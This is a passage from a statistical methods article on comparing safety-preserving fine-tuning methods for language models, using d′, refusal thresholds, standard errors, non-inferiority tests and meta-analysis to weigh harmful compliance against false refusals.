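The million-request example counts each request once, but a determined user can resend a refused request. If attempts are independent, the chance of answering at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, for Model A and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, for Model B. Repetition strengthens the case for a low threshold. If all 1,000 harmful requests came from people who would try ten times, the number that Model B stops beyond Model A would rise from 80 to 468, and the break-even ratio would fall from 2,500 to about 430.

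In Larsen's study, repeated attempts with the same wording were far from independent. The study sent 876 harmful requests to each of the four models 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, the response changed between refusal, partial help and compliance at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%) ever produced full compliance. The average compliance rate was at least 3% at every temperature, so if the attempts had been independent, at least 46% of the combinations would have produced full compliance at least once (author's calculation).

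A model's miss rate therefore seems to come mostly from particular requests that it answers fairly often, rather than from a small chance of failure on every request. For requests that ever succeeded, the median expected number of attempts was two. Simply repeating a request adds less risk than the 65% figure suggests, although users who also reword their requests may find more that work.

Like malicious users, honest users can try again after a refusal, which reduces the harm of a false refusal. A developer who counts repeated attempts by one group should also count them by the other.

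### Who bears the costs

A chat model's errors affect the company that runs it, its users and the public differently, so they have reason to prefer different thresholds. When the model refuses a harmless request, the user loses the help and the company may lose the user. Much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on third parties. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues roughly estimated that unsafe answers would cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year in legal liability. A company that counted only this liability would have little reason to accept many false refusals, even if the public wanted it to.

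Organisations also differ in the error rates they can tolerate. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, calls a false-refusal rate of 7.8% unacceptable for a public service and aims for less than 3%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that neither a strict nor a permissive model is best everywhere, because strict models are less usable and permissive ones need stronger moderation afterwards.

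A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not control the whole refusal threshold, because the provider may also run a filter that fine-tuning doesn't change. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the provider's filter stopped 517 of 5,914 benign test prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, before or while the model was answering. These made up half of all refusals in that test.

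These disagreements rule out a single correct threshold, but they don't prevent comparisons between models. Smits points out that decision-makers often don't need an exact cost ratio, only a sense of which error matters more. According to Vickers and colleagues, a model is worth recommending if it has the highest net benefit across the range of preferences that reasonable people hold. If everyone concerned puts the ratio between 100 and 5,000, they should all choose Model C.

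### Reporting without choosing the costs

A paper on a fine-tuning method can let readers choose their own costs by publishing both error rates for each category of harm and describing the benign requests. It can also include a decision curve for several values of p, which is more useful than an average over every possible cost ratio. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the objection that such an average is worthless to someone who already knows which side of a crossing point their own ratio is on.

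The paper can also report ΔFA/ΔH, the percentage points that the method adds to the false refusal rate for each point it removes from the harmful compliance rate. Readers can multiply this by their own (1 − p)/p to get the break-even cost ratio, if the benign test requests resemble their traffic.

This figure varies widely between models in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts and XSTest's harmless ones, supervised replay (ER) added 0.56 points of false refusals to Mistral for each point of harmful compliance it prevented, relative to the base model. For Llama, which rarely complied to begin with, it added about 13 points (author's calculation). At the same p, a harmful answer would need roughly 20 times as much weight to justify ER on Llama as on Mistral.

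The costs of the two errors don't affect the choice between two models when one has lower rates of both. On the same tests, Llama had slightly lower rates of both errors than the base model after distillation alone (DER) and slightly higher rates of both after the combined method (DER++), so DER would be better than the base model at any cost ratio and DER++ would be worse. However, the differences in harmful compliance are within sampling error. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose should take the option with the highest expected benefit even if its lead isn't statistically significant. But a paper that recommends a method for other models and data makes a more general claim, so it needs to give margins of error for both rates.

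## How to compare two fine-tuning methods

A fair comparison of two fine-tuning methods changes only the method. Both models start from the same base model, train on the same data for the same number of updates, and answer the same harmful and benign prompts, and the same judge labels all the answers. If anything else differs, it could explain a difference in d′. For instance, changing only the benign prompts turned Llama's apparent gain from plain fine-tuning into a loss.

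Papers that introduce new methods often don't match each other's experimental setups this closely. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined the papers that introduced Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, two highly cited variants of LoRA that aim to preserve safety. The experiments used different trained layers, hyperparameters, harmful questions and judges, so we can't tell from the published numbers which method is better.

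### Controls, task scores and checkpoints

Both methods should be compared with the base model and a plainly fine-tuned model on the same test. The base model shows how much discrimination there was to preserve, and the plainly fine-tuned model shows how much of it is lost without a special method. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of strengthening Llama-2-7B's safety training, then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. They didn't fine-tune an ordinary safety-trained model on the same examples, so, as they acknowledge, their results rank the three methods but don't show how much any of them helps.

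A method can also keep a model safe by preventing it from learning much, so the comparison needs a task score as well as the two error rates. This score can vary a lot depending on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is tested. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths with ordinary LoRA, the most accurate checkpoint solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the safety questions. With Safe LoRA, the safest checkpoint gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the safety questions but solved only 49.7% of the problems, while the most accurate one gave harmful answers to 3.2% and solved 67.8%. Compared with ordinary LoRA, Safe LoRA therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points or by less than one, depending on which checkpoint a developer would keep.

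Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they see any safety results, and use it for both methods. Picking the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers on the test questions makes a method look safer than it is, because part of that low count is due to chance and won't carry over to new questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend tuning every method towards the same task goal.

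### When one method is simply better

One method dominates another if it makes fewer errors of both kinds, as Model C does compared with Model A. Shifting a threshold can't reduce both kinds of error. If its task score is no worse, the dominant method is the better choice regardless of how much each kind of error matters. A claim of dominance needs evidence for both differences. Each can be tested at the usual 5% level, without a correction for running two tests, because the claim requires both results to be significant.

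More often, one method refuses more of both harmful and harmless requests. If d′ is about the same, as with Models A and B, the methods differ mainly in their threshold for refusing, and the choice between them depends on how bad it is to answer a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one.

Models B and C are harder to compare. Model B refuses more requests of both kinds, and its d′ is lower by 0.7. If the variances are equal, Model C is the better detector. But a single ROC line with a slope of 0.36 on the z scale would also pass through both points, and if that were the true line, the models would differ only in threshold. The lowest slope that Cacioli measured, on a different task, was 0.52, so Model C probably discriminates better, but only a measured ROC curve could confirm this.

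The comparison is simpler if researchers can adjust how often each model refuses, for example through a refusal token or a first-token score. They can then set both models to the same false-refusal rate and compare their hit rates. They should choose the settings using a separate group of benign prompts, because settings fitted to the test prompts will match the models' false-refusal rates more closely on those prompts than on new ones.

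### The standard error of d′

A hit rate H from n₁ harmful prompts has a sampling variance of H(1 − H)/n₁. Near H, a small change in the rate changes z(H) by 1/φ(z_H) times as much, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The variance of z(H) is therefore about H(1 − H)/[n₁φ(z_H)²]. The same reasoning applies to FA and the n₀ benign prompts. Because the two sets of prompts are separate, the variances add, which gives the formula behind the standard errors for the replay experiments:

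Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/[n₁φ(z_H)²] + FA(1 − FA)/[n₀φ(z_FA)²]

This approximation comes from Gourevitch and Galanter (1967), in *A significance test for one parameter isosensitivity functions*.

With 250 prompts of each kind, the standard error of d′ is 0.15 for Model A and 0.20 for Model B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.20²), or 0.25. In a test that treats the results as independent samples, the difference is therefore significant only if the measured d′ values are at least about 0.5 apart. A true difference of 0.5 would reach significance only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two models like Model A, researchers would need about 1,000 prompts of each kind (author's calculation).

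Threshold shifts are easier to detect than changes in discrimination. The standard error of c is half that of d′, so the gap of 0.76 in c between Models A and B is about six standard errors. A few hundred prompts are often enough to show that a method moved the threshold, but too few to show whether it also changed discrimination.

The approximation is inaccurate near 0 and 1. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated tests with 20 to 80 trials of each kind and found that the approximation severely overestimates the variance in some conditions. They recommend Miller's method, which computes z for every possible number of hits and weights each value by its binomial probability. If a model answers one of 250 harmful prompts, the approximation gives z(H) a standard error of 0.34 and Miller's method gives 0.21 (author's calculation). Miller's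 figure is lower partly because the correction for perfect scores caps z.

Some tests are too small to compare two methods, whichever formula is used. After harmful fine-tuning, one of Akram and colleagues' models refused five of ten harmful prompts and another refused two. They report that this difference is not significant (p = 0.35) and that the 95% interval for the 50% refusal rate runs from 24% to 76%. They also trained one configuration twice, and it refused 20% of the prompts the first time and 40% the second. They estimate that distinguishing 50% from 20% would take about forty prompts per model, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred. They used no benign prompts, so even a much larger version of the test would not give a d′.

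### Using the same prompts for both methods

Two models that answer the same prompts tend to find the same ones difficult, and a paired test takes advantage of this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error of the difference between models, which depends on the correlation r between their scores on individual prompts:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

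Suppose models trained with two methods refuse 225 and 235 of the same 250 harmful prompts. The difference isn't significant if the results are treated as independent samples (p = 0.10). McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If the second model refuses 12 prompts that the first answers, and the first refuses only 2 that the second answers, the split of 12 to 2 gives p = 0.01. If the models never miss the same prompt, the split is 25 to 15 and p is 0.15. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the totals alone, so a paper should publish the models' answers or at least the number of disagreements.

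Pairing also makes comparisons of d′ more precise, but the gain is limited. If Model B refused every prompt that Model A refuses, plus some others, the standard error of the difference in d′ would fall from 0.25 to 0.19 (author's calculation). The two values would still have to differ by about 0.4 to be distinguishable.

Related prompts provide less independent evidence than unrelated ones. OR-Bench's harmless prompts, for example, include several rewrites of the same toxic request, and a model that wrongly refuses one rewrite is likely to refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups of five, 250 prompts provide about as much information as 114 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* corrects for this by including the covariance between related prompts in the standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows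 that a mixed-effects model with a random term for each group leads to the same correction if prompts within every group are equally correlated.

A paper that compares many methods will also find some differences by chance. Seven methods make 21 pairs, and at the 5% level about one would look significant even if all the methods were equal. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts the p-values for every pair tested, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

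### Variation between training runs

More prompts give a more precise measurement of one trained model. They don't show what would happen if someone trained it again with another random seed. Botella and Suero (2019), in *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics*, describe the same problem with human observers, who differ in sensitivity and in criterion. If μ is the average hit rate across observers, σ² the variance of their true hit rates and N the number of trials, an observed hit rate has the variance

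μ(1 − μ)/N + σ²(N − 1)/N

The first term shrinks as N grows, while the second approaches σ². They warn against using the formula for a single observer's d′ on a group of observers who may differ. In fine-tuning, each training run is an observer.

The second term can be large. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, Llama's harmful compliance after plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 16.8 points across three task orders, whereas sampling 240 prompts would alone produce one of only about 3 points. Across their three random seeds, Llama's refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts was 11 points higher after ER than after DER, but the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 22 points (author's calculation).

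Bootstrapping can account for variation across both prompts and runs. Researchers randomly draw training runs, harmful prompts and benign prompts separately, each with replacement. For each prompt drawn, they include every model's answer, and they draw related prompts as a group. They then recompute both rates, d′, c and the differences between methods, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its 95% interval. With only three runs, the bootstrap captures on average two thirds of the variance due to training, so a paper should also list each run's result.

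Calculating d′ for each run and then averaging is safer than averaging the rates first. Two runs with hit rates of 99% and 81% have an average z(H) of 1.60, but z of their average rate, 90%, is 1.28.

### Showing that a method does no harm

Many papers claim that a method improves safety without making the model less helpful. A non-significant rise in false refusals doesn't support this claim, since a small enough test will miss almost any rise. In a non-inferiority test, researchers state in advance the largest rise they would accept, called the margin. The results support the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below the margin.

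Suppose two models each refuse 25 of 250 benign prompts. If the samples are treated as independent, a one-sided 95% interval for the difference in refusal rates still includes a rise of up to 4.4 percentage points. A test would need about 2,800 benign prompts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point rise when there is no rise, or fewer if it pairs the models' answers by prompt. How large a rise is acceptable depends on its consequences.

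The same approach works for task scores and for d′. Researchers who claim that a method preserves the base model's discrimination would have to show that d′ fell by less than a stated margin. For a model like Model A and a margin of 0.3, this takes about 800 prompts of each kind (author's calculation). Researchers can also combine the two kinds of test. If a method clearly reduces harmful compliance compared with another method and is non-inferior on false refusals and task score, it is a good replacement even if it doesn't strictly dominate the other method.

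### Combining papers with different thresholds

Medical reviewers often have to combine studies that used different cut-offs for the same test. Averaging the hit rates and false-alarm rates separately is misleading. For example, Model A refuses 59% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones at one threshold, and 98% and 30% at another. The averages are about 79% and 15.5%, which give a d′ of 1.8 instead of 2.56. Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2013), in *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, conclude that a single overall pair of rates is inappropriate when thresholds vary, and recommend modelling the two rates jointly.

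Rutter and Gatsonis (2001), in *A hierarchical regression approach to meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy evaluations*, introduced a model that gives each study its own accuracy α and its own threshold parameter θ. In terms of refusals, it is

logit(H) = (θ + α/2) · e^(−β/2)

logit(FA) = (θ − α/2) · e^(β/2)

where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. When β is 0, α is the difference between the two logits and θ is their average. These are close relatives of d′ and −c, with the logit in place of z. The shape parameter β allows the two distributions of evidence to differ in width. All studies share one value of β, since a single operating point can't determine the shape of a curve. The model assumes that α and θ vary between studies according to normal distributions. Setting α to its mean and varying θ gives the summary ROC curve.

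Reitsma, Glas and colleagues (2005) instead model the logits of sensitivity and specificity directly, as a correlated pair, in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures*. If studies differ mainly in threshold, the correlation should be negative. Harbord and Whiting (2009) explain in *metandi* that the two approaches are the same model, parameterized differently, as long as neither includes explanatory variables.

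Harbord and Whiting apply the model to 17 studies of a scan used to detect whether cervical cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. The summary sensitivity is 67% and the specificity 84%. The standard deviation between studies is 0.89 for α and 0.35 for θ, so these studies seem to differ more in accuracy than in threshold. The correlation is 0.24, but its interval runs from −0.61 to 0.83, so even 17 studies leave a lot of doubt about how much of the variation comes from thresholds.

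Using Reitsma and colleagues' approach across fine-tuning papers would require each paper to report the number of refusals and the number of prompts for both harmful and benign requests. The papers would also need to use similar prompts and judges, or vary enough in both for the statistical model to estimate their effects. The model can estimate these effects separately for harmful and benign requests.

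Each paper should also test the competing methods side by side. According to *Empirical evidence of the importance of comparative studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (2013), reviews that compare medical tests often use a different set of studies for each test. Leeflang and colleagues note that this would not be acceptable in a review of treatments. With fine-tuning, one method could appear better only because its papers started from safer base models.

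### Applying the procedure to a published comparison

Alssum and colleagues followed much of the procedure. They fine-tuned the same safety-trained Llama-2-7B with every method, and used the same data, LoRA settings and judges. They did not report uncertainty intervals, repeated runs or the safety-trained model's results before fine-tuning. They measured false refusals for only four methods, and only when a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

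The table shows those results. Lisa is an existing defence that, like DER, uses safety examples during fine-tuning. LwF stands for Learning without Forgetting. The author calculated d′ and c, using 1 minus harmful compliance as the hit rate.

| | Harmful compliance | Benign refused | d′ | c | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths**, plain | 76.7% | 1.3% | 1.50 | 1.48 | 22.4% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 18.0% | 3.01 | −0.59 | 20.0% |
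| DER | 2.3% | 14.4% | 3.06 | −0.47 | 20.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.81 | −0.02 | 20.4% |
| **Film reviews**, plain | 78.3% | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.55 | 94.5% |
| Lisa | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.88 | −0.07 | 95.1% |
| DER | 5.9% | 8.9% | 2.91 | −0.11 | 94.3% |
| LwF | 2.1% | 1.4% | 4.23 | 0.08 | 94.5% |
| **Code**, plain | 86.9% | 0.9% | 1.24 | 1.74 | 20.1% |
| Lisa | 1.2% | 23.5% | 2.98 | −0.77 | 17.1% |
| DER | 1.7% | 16.1% | 3.11 | −0.56 | 19.5% |
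| LwF | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.75 | 0.16 | 18.3% |

DER and Lisa have a higher d′ than plain fine-tuning, and a threshold shift can't explain the difference. On the z scale, the lines from the plain model to each of them have slopes between 2.1 and 2.4, which is too steep for a threshold shift. The result also doesn't depend on the exact number of false refusals. After maths training, the plain model refused one harmless prompt in 77, and it would have had to refuse only about one in 13,000 to match DER's d′. Neither method dominates plain fine-tuning, though, because both refuse far more harmless prompts.

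The differences between DER and Lisa look like threshold shifts. Alssum and colleagues favour DER partly because it refuses fewer harmless prompts at a similar level of safety. But if DER's threshold were shifted to match Lisa's false-refusal rate, the ROC equation predicts that DER would comply with 1.6% of harmful prompts for maths, 6.2% for film reviews and 0.8% for code. Lisa's actual rates were 1.8%, 6.6% and 1.2%. If each rate came from 1,000 independent answers, the methods' d′ values would differ by less than one standard error on every task. Across both methods and all three tasks, d′ stays between 2.88 and 3.11 while c ranges from −0.77 to −0.07, so all six models seem to act like one detector at different thresholds.

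LwF appears to be the best detector. On film reviews, it does better than both DER and Lisa on refusals, and its task score is within a point of theirs. However, its harmful-compliance rates of 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% are identical to the rates Alssum and colleagues report for LwF after training on entirely harmless data. Every other method they tested on both kinds of data became less safe on every task when a tenth of the data was harmful, and LwF became far less safe on maths when the harmful share rose to 20%. The matching figures could be a copying error, so LwF's advantage needs confirmation.

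Each d′ value also relies on a false-refusal rate averaged over three very different test sets, XSTest, OR-Bench's full set and its hard subset. DER's 14.4% on maths could be the average of 3%, 3% and 37%, for example, and averaging the z values of those rates instead would raise d′ by 0.3. Separate results for each set would remove this uncertainty.

Most of the task scores are too close to rank. Alssum and colleagues used 500 maths problems, so the 95% interval for DER's 1.6-point loss runs from a 3.5-point gain to a 6.7-point loss. On the 164-problem code test, DER solved one fewer problem than plain fine-tuning. These results are compatible with no loss, but they would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

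For the remaining comparisons, Alssum and colleagues measured harmful compliance and task scores but not false refusals. When the training data were entirely harmless, DER complied with 0.5% to 0.7% of harmful requests. A-GEM, which blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored safety examples, complied with 0.4% to 1.6% and scored slightly higher than DER on all three tasks. Refresh Learning, another method that replays safety examples, had the lowest harmful compliance, at 0.2% or less. However, its accuracy on film reviews was 87.3%, compared with 95.4% for plain fine-tuning, a loss of more than six standard errors and too large to be explained by chance. Without false-refusal rates, we can't tell which of the three methods discriminates best.

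The evidence that DER is robust has the same gap. With 30% harmful data, DER complied with 4.8% of harmful requests, Lisa with 7.1% and LwF with 59.9%. DER is clearly safer than LwF there, but this may be partly because it refuses more harmless prompts. On Gemma-2B, Lisa complied with fewer harmful requests than DER (0.6% against 4.0%) but solved far fewer maths problems (21.0% against 32.6%), so neither is better on both available measures. Testing these models and the original safety-trained model on the same three sets of harmless prompts would show which differences are threshold shifts, without any further training.
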